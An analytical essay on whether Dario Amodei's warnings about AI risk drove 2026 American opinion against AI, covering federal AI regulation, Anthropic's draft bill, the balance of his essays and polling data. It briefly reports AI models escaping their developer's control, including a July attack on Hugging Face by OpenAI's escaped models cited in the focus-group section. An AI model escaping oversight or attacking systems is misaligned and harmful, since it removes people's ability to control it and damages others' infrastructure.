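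Republican leaders turned him down within days. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on two Sunday television programs that the companies had a responsibility to make AI safe (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Trump rejected calls to slow AI development, citing competition from China, according to a *Washington Post* report that Saunders linked to. Sacks told Amodei to go ahead and slow down, since Anthropic was the frontier, and to stop pretending that he needed anyone's permission.

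Sacks had a point about the things Anthropic can do alone, and Amodei had just promised one of them. Sacks's reply is weaker on speed, because if Anthropic slowed down and OpenAI did not, OpenAI would take the lead and models would keep improving at about the same rate. The House had an AI vote scheduled that week, but according to Saunders the bill was about who pays for electrical substations.

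On September 29, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei later wrote that the Accord called for steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had promised.

Trump rejected a slowdown in September, but the Accord shows that he did not reject all oversight. However, a company that breaks a voluntary promise pays no fine, and the next president could drop the arrangement. The measures from this period differ greatly in legal force.

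| Measure | Date | Status in early December 2026 | Can a government enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 2025 | In force | Yes, through civil penalties |
| Trump's order on state AI laws | December 2025 | In force | It directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law |
| Directive on Fable 5 | June 2026 | Ended | Yes, Anthropic had to comply |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | September 2026 | Work has begun | No |
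| White House Accord | September 2026 | Signed, voluntary | No |

So Baker was still right about federal law in December. The only federal action described here that a frontier company had to obey was improvised, and Amodei had not asked for it.

### The bill Anthropic wrote

In October, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. AI safety advocates then accused the company of wanting too little regulation, whereas earlier critics had mostly accused Amodei of wanting too much.

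Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to independent evaluators. Hashim (2026) added in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking it.

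The draft would also have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and stopped states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Obernolte and Trahan's bill, by then called the FRONTIER Act, would override much the same laws. But Hashim judged Anthropic's draft much weaker than the bill overall, partly because it let evaluators certify themselves. Anthropic's June framework had proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies couldn't choose a lenient one.

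Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded in a statement quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said the draft put Anthropic's framework into legislative language because policymakers had asked to see it, and did not include everything the company wanted. He said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety law only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that any preemption should be narrow, "even scalpel-like". The draft left child protection, whistleblower laws and liability under state common law to the states. He promised to revise it so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut a model down.

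Cimino said that courts should apply a meaningful standard to blocking models because the government could abuse that power, but that the bar shouldn't be so high that nobody ever used it. He defended the thresholds as coming directly from California law, but said it was probably time to reconsider them. California uses them to define the disasters that a company must plan for, while Anthropic's draft used them to define how bad things had to look before the government could step in.

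Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was not satisfied and argued that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it in court afterwards when a mistake might be impossible to undo. Anthropic had reason to fear such a power after June, and Hashim read the draft as the company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious administration.

Sacks's theory doesn't fit the draft well. A company that wanted to crush its rivals with strict rules would not propose rules weaker than those already in a bipartisan House bill. The draft also doesn't describe a DMV, since companies could release models without approval unless the government won in court. But the draft supports the more general suspicion that Anthropic will shape rules to suit itself when it gets the chance.

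Amodei's role in the draft is unclear. In early December he said the team had gone beyond its intended task and that he had not read the text, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). That makes the draft weaker evidence of what he personally believes. It is also odd that he had not read it, since he has often said that everything depends on what the regulation contains.

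Anthropic influenced other bills too. In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were working on an AI safety bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Sources said it was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027 (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Punchbowl reported that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold by late October (carried by Newsquawk, 2026). Whatever the disagreements were, a company that had lost the argument over regulation could not usually stall a bill that the majority leader was helping to write.

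### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation for the new Congress, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026). Candidates for governor who had promised tougher rules for data centers also won in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia. If Congress passes a strong AI law, Baker will have concluded too early that Amodei had lost the argument.

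On November 30 Amodei published his most detailed legislative proposal so far. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* listed five elements that an effective law should have: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace the frontier. Parekh explained that the government could block a training run inside a company as well as a public release, and that a qualified agency could hold back models that reached certain levels of capability without matching safeguards. Parekh thought that together these powers came close to a license to train.

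Sacks's label fits this proposal much better than it fitted anything Amodei wrote to Baker in August. A company that needs an agency's agreement to keep training a model is in something like a queue. But Amodei asked for a defined administrative process to prevent secretive or arbitrary decisions, which distinguishes his plan from what the White House did in June. He also dropped his September idea of limiting the computing power that companies may use for research into stronger models. He now preferred limits tied to capability, because they reward a company for making its models safer.

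On preemption, he moved away from Anthropic's October draft. He wrote that a federal law "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He added that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz, who had attacked the draft, strongly agreed with both points.

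Amodei's proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, argued that Congress, not the states, should control a technology so central to national security and foreign relations. In an essay published the same day as Amodei's, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, but Parekh noted that they gave the government no role in enforcing those limits.

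Any bill will also need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expected the threat of a veto to push Congress toward lighter rules. Amodei could therefore get a federal AI law in 2027 that requires tests and audits but leaves out the power to stop a training run.

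## Was Amodei's message mostly negative?

When Baker asked Amodei to be more positive, he assumed that Amodei had been mostly negative. Amodei denied this, writing that his messaging had been "about equally balanced between risks and benefits", as PYMNTS quoted him. He blamed social media clips for the gloomy impression. As evidence of balance, he pointed to one major essay on AI's risks and one on its benefits, according to Fortune (2026).

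Amodei's essays lean toward risk, but only by about three to two. However, they are very long, and most people probably know his views from headlines and short clips, where the balance could be completely different.

Amodei had explained a year earlier why he cares about the benefits. His father died in 2006 of an illness that doctors could then cure about half the time. Three or four years later, the cure rate was roughly 95%, according to Fortune (2025). Amodei said this taught him how urgent such problems are. In an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, transcribed by Singju Post, he said that he and Anthropic had often explained AI's benefits better than people who call themselves optimists. He said he felt "obligated to warn about the risks" because the world could be so good if everything went right.

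It is hard to believe that Amodei is indifferent to what AI could do for medicine, given his father's death. But he could care a great deal about cures and still talk mostly about danger in public.

### The three essays

Amodei published his hopeful essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, first, in October 2024. It describes the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", meaning AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and running as millions of copies. He told Baker he wrote it because he "didn't feel the AI industry was painting an inspiring enough picture". He gave much the same reason in the essay, where he wrote that fear motivates people but "we need hope as well".

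His main argument is that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. He estimated that about one major discovery a year, such as a new way to edit genes, drives more than half of the field's progress. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often years later than they could have, so he thinks a huge supply of talented AI researchers could make them at least ten times as fast. He didn't expect progress to be a hundred times faster, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. He thought the results could include the end of most cancer, cures for most mental illness and lifespans of 150 years.

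He was less confident about politics and work. He saw no strong reason to think AI would favor democracy or peace, and he expected it to become so capable and cheap in the long run that the current economic system would no longer make sense. The optimistic essay therefore already contained a version of his warning about jobs.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei turned to the dangers of AI: systems that act against people, individuals who use AI to kill on a large scale, governments or companies that use it to seize power, economic upheaval, and hard-to-predict side effects. Some passages are very alarming. For example, he reported that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested AI models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to making a biological weapon.

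But Amodei rejected the idea that disaster is inevitable, and wrote that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully. Four of the essay's five main sections end with possible defenses. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for these defenses than for its warnings. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read it as a sequel that covered the dangers after the first essay had covered the upsides.

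The third essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, followed in June and was mostly about what governments should do. One of its five sections is about getting the benefits sooner, and the others cover safety rules, job losses, government power and competition with autocracies. In the benefits section, Amodei warned that AI could overwhelm drug regulators with new treatments, when a drug candidate already takes seven or eight years to get through the process. He denied that he was trying to be a "prophet of doom".

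Amodei also rejected the view that AI needs better marketing, two months before Baker recommended something close to it. He wrote that people worry about AI because "they correctly perceive that its risks are real". He thought hostility to data centers largely expressed wider economic anxieties about AI. Here he conceded more to Baker than he did in his August reply, since he was one of the best-known people voicing those anxieties.

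| Essay | Date | Approximate length | Main sections on benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | October 2024 | 91,000 characters (14,000 words) | 5 of 5 |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | January 2026 | 131,000 characters (20,000 words) | 0 of 5 |
| *Policy on the AI Exponential* | June 2026 | 37,000 characters (5,600 words) | 1 of 5 |

The simplest measure of the balance counts all of the first essay as benefits and all of the second as risks. Benefits then make up about 41% of the text by character count. Adding the third essay, and counting a fifth of it as benefits, lowers the share to about 38%.

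This method is crude because it counts Amodei's doubts about democracy as benefits, since they appear in the hopeful essay, and counts his description of the software that stops Claude from helping to make biological weapons as risk, though many readers would find that reassuring. Still, a share of around 40% makes "about equally balanced" a generous but not false description of the essays.

The description became less accurate after August. Amodei's two later essays on pacing the frontier were mainly about danger, so only one of these five essays is mostly hopeful. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) observed in October that warnings from AI companies had recently become more dire.

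Equal space may be the wrong standard. Alexander cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Someone who sees that much risk could reasonably spend 60% or much more of his essays on the dangers.

### What Amodei said about his own habits

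The best evidence against Amodei's denial is in the introduction to his own hopeful essay, written nearly two years before Baker's post. Amodei acknowledged there that he and Anthropic had not talked much about the benefits of powerful AI, and he expected to keep talking "a lot about risks" overall. He also wrote that some people saw him as a pessimist or "doomer".

Amodei gave several reasons for talking more about AI's dangers than its benefits. He thought market forces would produce many of the benefits whatever he said, while people could still greatly change how likely the dangers were. He also thought an AI company that praises its own technology can sound like it is spreading propaganda. He disliked executives who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and he thought a science-fiction tone made people take the subject less seriously.

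So the emphasis on risk was deliberate, at least in 2024. Amodei may have become more balanced later, but Baker could have formed his impression without seeing a misleading clip.

Baker also has a good answer to the argument about market forces. Companies can't deliver the benefits if voters stop them from building data centers. Amodei himself wrote that regulation or misplaced fears had held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. He also wrote that people usually adopt a technology when the choice is individual, and that the technologies that stall tend to depend on collective political decisions. AI depends on both kinds of decision, since data centers need permits.

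### The forecast about jobs

The first two essays take more than two hours to read at 250 words a minute. Mowshowitz thought the second was meant for people who already knew the basics. The jobs forecast fits into a headline, so it probably reached a much larger audience.

In January, Amodei restated his 2025 forecast that AI "could displace half of all entry-level white collar jobs" within one to five years, even as it sped up economic growth and scientific progress. The forecast doesn't cover experienced office workers or people who work with their hands, and it describes a possibility that could take until 2030. Some critics missed the time range and thought he meant that AI was already displacing workers, though he agreed it probably wasn't.

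Others dropped a different condition. In August Ma wrote that Amodei had predicted AI could wipe out 50% of white-collar jobs, leaving out the words "entry-level". The omission makes the forecast far more drastic, since many white-collar jobs are not entry-level. Ma was reporting Amodei's defense of his own record, so a forecast can lose its conditions even in a fairly sympathetic news article.

Amodei's reasons for the forecast are more careful than the headline. When machines do 90% of a job, he argued, workers can concentrate on the remaining 10% and produce ten times as much, so wages and even employment may rise. This happened in farming for a while, until machines took over nearly all the work and most farmers had to find other jobs. They could move to factories because machines couldn't do everything there either. Amodei fears that AI will be different because it is improving very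 quickly and could also learn the new jobs people would move into.

This argument helps explain how Amodei could go from warning of an employment crisis in April 2026 to calling AI a multiplier of output by August, as Ma reported. The two claims can both be true, because AI multiplies what a worker produces while it can't do the whole job, and may replace the worker once it can. Amodei had made the hopeful half of the argument as early as 2024, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, so he didn't invent it to please investors before Anthropic's share sale. But he could choose which half to emphasize, and the hopeful half was more convenient for a company about to go public.

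Amodei had not withdrawn the warning either. In June he still saw a "decent possibility" that AI would cause significant and lasting job loss despite everyone's efforts. He said he wanted to prevent this and had warned about it so that governments and companies could prepare. He also said Anthropic tries to help customers do more with the employees they have.

His hopeful examples don't always reassure people. In the same essay he predicted that AI would let one person build a billion-dollar company, and noted that teams of a few people were already earning hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. This is exciting for people who want to start a business, but companies with so few employees are not very reassuring to people who want to be hired.

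### How clips change the balance

Long interviews give Amodei room to discuss both the promise and the perils of AI, but someone who posts a thirty-second clip has to choose between them. *Anthropic's CEO*, an episode of Ross Douthat's *New York Times* podcast *Interesting Times*, introduced him with one clip about curing cancer and another in which he called the pace of AI "such a crisis" that almost all our effort should go into getting through it, according to the transcript. Douthat then chose to begin with the promise before getting to the perils.

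Some evidence suggests that alarming messages spread further on social media. In September an Anthropic employee of four months, whom Fortune (2026) identified as Jacob Coxon, warned on X that AI could end humanity. The warning drew 142 million views, according to Axios, about twenty times the 7 million for Amodei's reply to Baker. But these are two unusual posts by different people, and a warning of human extinction is more startling than a long defense of a communications strategy. The comparison can't show how clips of Amodei himself perform.

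An example with invented numbers shows how much the difference could matter. Suppose people post ten hopeful clips of Amodei and ten alarming ones, all the same length. Each hopeful clip gets 100,000 views and each alarming clip gets 1 million. The hopeful clips would have 1 million views in total and the alarming ones 10 million, so about 91% of views would be of alarming clips. Baker would be right that the public mostly heard bad news, even though Amodei gave both sides equal time, as he says.

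The balance of the essays hardly matters in this example. If hopeful material made up 41% of the clips instead of half, the alarming share of views would rise only from 91% to about 94%. Following Baker's advice wouldn't change that share much either. If Amodei produced twice as many hopeful clips, 83% of views would still be alarming, and he would need ten hopeful clips for every alarming one to make the views equal. Even then, people would have watched the alarming clips as often as before, so more optimism would help only if it offset the effect of the warnings.

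The real ratio could be much lower than ten. Researchers could estimate it by collecting a random sample of Amodei's public statements and the clips people made from them, asking readers to rate each one as hopeful or alarming, and weighting the ratings by audience size.

### Is Amodei responsible for the clips?

The answer depends partly on whether a clip changes Amodei's meaning. He can fairly complain when someone cuts "entry-level" out of his forecast, but less so when someone posts the forecast word for word and leaves out what he said about cancer ten minutes earlier. That clip is one-sided, but he made the forecast and meant it.

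Amodei also knew how social media treats AI risk. In January he wrote that some of the least sensible voices on the subject had risen to the top in 2023 and 2024, often through sensationalist social media accounts, and that a backlash had clearly been inevitable. He called the same essay an attempt "to jolt people awake", so a reader who came away alarmed hadn't misunderstood it.

A speaker who expects people to clip him can put the conditions in the same sentence as the frightening number, or leave out the number if it is only a guess. But it would be unreasonable to ask him to avoid every alarming statement that someone might post out of context, because then nobody could warn the public about anything, and people need to hear about real dangers even from a bad clip.

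Amodei can't blame everything on clips, since Anthropic itself chose the gravestones in its World Cup advertisement. Fortune argued that when Amodei keeps associating Anthropic with "safety", he implies that the rest of the AI industry is unsafe. An airline that advertised how rarely its planes crash would have a similar effect. Counting hopeful and alarming passages would miss this effect, because a sentence about safety that its writer finds reassuring can worry listeners.

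### Were his remedies too weak for his warnings?

Shakeel Hashim, who later criticized Anthropic's draft bill, made nearly the opposite complaint to Baker's. In January, he argued in Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* that Amodei described a civilizational emergency and then proposed timid policies. Amodei thought powerful AI might be only a year or two away, yet he wanted to start with laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices and add stricter rules once there was more evidence.

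Hashim pointed out that California took almost three years after ChatGPT's launch to pass a fairly light disclosure law. If binding rules took as long, they would arrive after the technology they were meant to control. He also thought the mismatch made it easy to dismiss Amodei as another executive exaggerating the danger to get the regulation he wanted. Amodei had already argued in the essay that strict rules written too early can waste effort on the wrong problems and provoke a backlash of their own. That worry is reasonable for regulation in general, but it is hard to reconcile with a deadline of one or two years.

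Amodei moved toward Hashim's position in June, when he called for binding rules, and went further in September, when he called for a slowdown. In *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, Olson (2026) was still not satisfied.

Baker wanted Amodei to change what he emphasized in public, while Hashim wanted Amodei's proposals to match his stated beliefs. Amodei could have done both by talking more about new medicines and demanding stricter laws. If Amodei is right that the public's main problem with AI companies is distrust, Hashim's criticism is more damaging, because people have good reason to distrust someone who announces an emergency and then asks for very little.

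## Did warnings from AI leaders turn Americans against AI?

Warnings from AI leaders probably frightened some Americans, but they can't account for most of the hostility. Concern rose most between late 2022 and the summer of 2023, about two years before Amodei's forecast about jobs. Several of the most common worries, such as privacy and misinformation, are not the ones he is known for. Amodei himself attributes the hostility to distrust, which fits much of the polling. But Americans distrusted companies and governments long before they disliked AI, so something else must have set off the change.

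Amodei blamed his own industry more than the phrase "crisis of trust" suggests. In the passage Willison (2026) copied, Amodei wrote that ordinary people always suspect companies and governments of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises. "That is totally on us," he wrote, and told his critics to complain about that instead of about messaging. So Amodei, like Baker, blames AI companies for the backlash, but for what they have failed to do rather than for what they say.

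### When opinion turned

Since 2021, the nonpartisan Pew Research Center has asked Americans nearly the same question about whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then rose to 52% by early August 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The latest survey, of 3,488 adults in June 2026, had a margin of error of 1.8 points, according to Pew Research Center's detailed results (2026), so the changes since 2023 are too small to mean much.

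OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two weeks before the December 2022 survey began. Over the next eight months, millions of people tried it and many more read about it, and they also read warnings about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and he put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, as Lichtenberg (2026) recalled in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. That same month, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

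Given this timing, AI leaders as a group may have helped turn opinion against AI in 2023. Amodei in particular is much harder to blame, since he was one of hundreds who signed that statement. There is also little evidence in Pew's polling that his later warnings turned Americans against AI. In June 2025, within weeks of his forecast about entry-level jobs, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited. A year later, after his essay on AI's dangers and many interviews, 52% were.

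The total stayed steady, but concern changed a lot within age groups. Among adults under 30 it rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. The older group probably follows the news at least as closely as the younger one, so its drop in concern would be odd if news coverage of frightening predictions were driving opinion.

Baker could plausibly reply that Amodei's forecast was about entry-level jobs, so young people had more reason to take it personally. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, more than in any other age group. But young people were also starting to experience the problem directly, and could have worried about it without hearing a chief executive's warning. Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* (2026)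 described payroll data on 4.6 million workers, analyzed by a team under the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was shrinking by 3.8% a year.

Quinnipiac University's polls fit Baker's argument better. The share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University (2026). The share who thought AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. Amodei made his forecast between the two polls. The March poll reached 1,397 adults by telephone, according to eMarketer's *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI* (2026), and had a margin of error of 3.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain changes this large.

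Most of that rise may have come from people who were previously undecided. The share expecting more good than harm fell by only 4 points, from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell by 7, from 18% to 11%. Warnings could have influenced undecided people more than those with settled views, but so could a higher electricity bill or a bad experience with a chatbot.

Attitudes toward AI improved for two years before they worsened in 2026, according to polls by Gallup and Bentley University reported in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Nearly four in ten adults now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% the year before. The share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the next decade fell from 75% to 73% in 2025 and then rose to 79%, according to Gallup (2026). AI leaders warned about the technology throughout this period, so the two years of improvement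 are hard to explain if their warnings were the main influence on opinion.

Pew may have missed the recent decline because of the answer choices it offers. A person who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is furious in 2026 would give the same answer both times. Another 37% choose "equally concerned and excited", and some of them may have become more concerned without changing their answer. Together, the polls suggest that opinion of AI worsened sharply in 2023 and again, by a smaller and less certain amount, between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Amodei's warnings could have contributed to the second decline.

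### What worries people

If Amodei's warnings shaped opinion, people should be worried about the things he warns about, and some are. In an April Fox News poll, 56% of voters thought AI hurt job creation and 21% thought it helped (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). But voters were even more negative about AI's effect on privacy, which 63% thought it harmed and 13% thought it helped. Privacy is not one of the main subjects of Amodei's warnings.

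In March, YouGov asked Americans about technology in general rather than AI. In *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation, 83% about privacy and 79% about children's development. Only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Surveys like this exaggerate how much people worry, since it's easy to agree that each item on a list is concerning. How the items compare is more informative, and about half as many people were concerned about human extinction as about misinformation.

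If Amodei's warnings influenced public opinion, they most likely did so on jobs, because he made the most quotable prediction about them. But Pew noted that job loss was already one of the top reasons for concern in 2021, when few Americans could have heard of him. People also fear job losses that he did not predict. His forecast was about entry-level office workers, but in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, said he could picture self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate.

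The Quinnipiac polls do give Baker's claim some support. In March 2026, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of people with jobs were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete. So most people who expect fewer job opportunities can't be generalizing from their own workplace, and must have got the idea elsewhere. Likely sources include predictions by AI executives, news of layoffs, friends who have lost work, and employers who blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

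Fear of losing control of AI was also common well before September 2026, but it had little political weight. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the beginning of June, in which 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely cared more about at least two other issues. People who rank extinction by AI below other concerns seem unlikely to be attending zoning meetings because of it.

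Until September, the backlash was mostly about tangible problems such as lost jobs, power bills and deepfakes, according to Axios. Platformer added that AI companies were buying so many memory and storage chips that other electronics became more expensive. Apple raised the prices of some computers and tablets by as much as 25%, and Microsoft announced an increase of $100 to $150 for its Xbox console. Customers who know why prices rose have a reason to resent AI that is unrelated to warnings from its leaders.

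### Distrust as a cause

Many Americans don't trust businesses or politicians to handle AI well. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 74% of respondents in a poll published on September 30 had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Semafor reported that only 27% of adults in the Bentley-Gallup poll trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 39% of the 2,140 adults polled by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC trusted neither party to do a good job on AI.

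However, these figures don't show whether Amodei's explanation or Baker's is right, because an executive who says his product could kill people may well cause distrust of the companies that make such products. Amodei traces distrust back decades, but the share of Quinnipiac's respondents who thought AI was being developed by people who did not represent their interests rose from 37% in April 2025 to 47% in March 2026.

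A better test is whether people who distrust institutions in general also think worse of AI. CBS News found that two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, and that these people were especially likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Amodei's theory predicts this result, but it would also appear if some people are pessimistic about everything.

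Distrust also can't by itself explain why opinion got worse, because it stayed about the same. In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, a share that had changed little since 2023. Amodei could say that distrust led people to assume the worst about each new development, such as chatbots, layoffs and data centers. But the warnings were among those developments, and a person who already suspected that technology companies would sacrifice workers would have taken Amodei's forecast as an admission that they would.

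The most interesting evidence for the trust explanation is the gap that has opened between liberals and conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned, compared with 44% of conservatives. Both groups had three more years of warnings, but only liberals became more worried.

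Control of the White House had also changed in between. For most of 2025 and early 2026, the Trump administration sided with AI companies that wanted fewer rules, and liberals had little faith in it. The Next Web (2026) cited a Pew survey from March 2025 in which 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States at least somewhat to regulate AI. People may find a dangerous technology more frightening when they distrust the government that is supposed to control it. That would explain the split among people who heard the same warnings, though liberals might have found the warnings more believable for some other reason.

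Party doesn't predict every kind of worry about AI. Clearer Thinking asked people about 16 concerns, including inequality and the suffering of AI systems, and found that political alignment had no significant effect on how concerned they were overall. Demographic factors, including age, sex and politics, together explained only 8% of the differences in how worried people were.

Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025, but the share was lower in many of the 24 other countries that Pew studied, according to Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*. People in those countries could read many of the same warnings, which suggests that warnings do not have the same effect everywhere. The difference doesn't show that warnings have no effect, because Americans probably hear more from Amodei than people in other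 countries do. Americans also live near more of the data centers and have to trust their own companies and government.

### What happens when researchers test the messages

Experiments can avoid some of these problems because researchers decide who sees a warning. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described harms it already causes, or emphasized its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them much more.

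This supports an important step in Baker's argument, because it shows that warnings can raise fear. But the researchers were studying whether talk of extinction distracts people from present problems, and their result doesn't show that frightened readers go on to oppose data centers or reject AI. Someone can be more afraid of a plane crash after reading about one and still want airlines to exist, with stricter inspections. The fear also might not last. Studies of political advertising have often found that most of an ad's effect disappears within days or weeks, though years of repeated warnings could have a more lasting effect.

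*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, tested warnings from Amodei by name. The firm held focus groups with liberal and conservative men and women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to a message to show their moment-to-moment reactions. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

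For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped models. The firm said this account had a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants who might earlier have dismissed the danger as fearmongering now had a real example of it. Most had not heard about the attack before, and many were horrified.

The focus groups are weaker evidence than an experiment. Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random, it changed other parts of the script between rounds, and it was looking for arguments that would win support for safety rules. It also gave no numbers for how far opinions moved. Still, the result counts against Baker's claim. If conservatives are unmoved by what AI executives say, Amodei's warnings can't be the reason many of them dislike AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing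 too quickly.

The liberal groups are better evidence for Baker's claim. They found the executives' warnings fairly convincing, and it was liberals who became more afraid of extinction after 2023. The warnings may therefore have affected liberals, perhaps because liberals already distrusted the companies and the administration. If so, Amodei would be partly responsible for the fear among liberals, but that wouldn't make him responsible for the backlash as a whole.

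Participants in the first round supported all six policies Engagious described, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The policies included government testing of AI systems, a switch to turn off AI in a crisis and more local control over data centers. People evidently didn't need to believe Amodei's most frightening predictions to want tighter control of AI companies.

### The warning of September 2026

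On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions, publicly backed him and estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Coxon's warning drew 142 million views, far more than earlier warnings had. Lichtenberg reported that a similar resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI drew 6.1 million views in 2024, and that one by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic drew about 1 million within two days in February 2026.

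If warnings turn people against AI, the largest one ever should have had a visible effect on polls. Few pollsters asked the same question shortly before and after it, but some rough comparisons are possible.

| Question | Before September 8 | After September 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI do more harm than good in daily life? | 55% more harm (Quinnipiac University, March 2026) | 53% more harm (Quinnipiac University, published September 30) |
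| Is AI developing too quickly? | 63% too quickly (Pew, February 2026) | 64% too quickly (Labow, September 24–28) |
| Could AI destroy humanity? | 53% likely (YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025) | 63% fear it could (Politico, mid-September) |

The Quinnipiac comparison is the best of the three, because the same pollster asked the same question both times. The share expecting more harm than good from AI fell by 2 points over six months. If the September poll's margin of error was about the same as March's, the margin of error for the change would be nearly 5 points, so a real rise of more than about 3 points is unlikely. Opinion could have improved over the summer and then worsened after Coxon's post, but there is no sign that the warning left Americans much more hostile to AI than they were in the spring.

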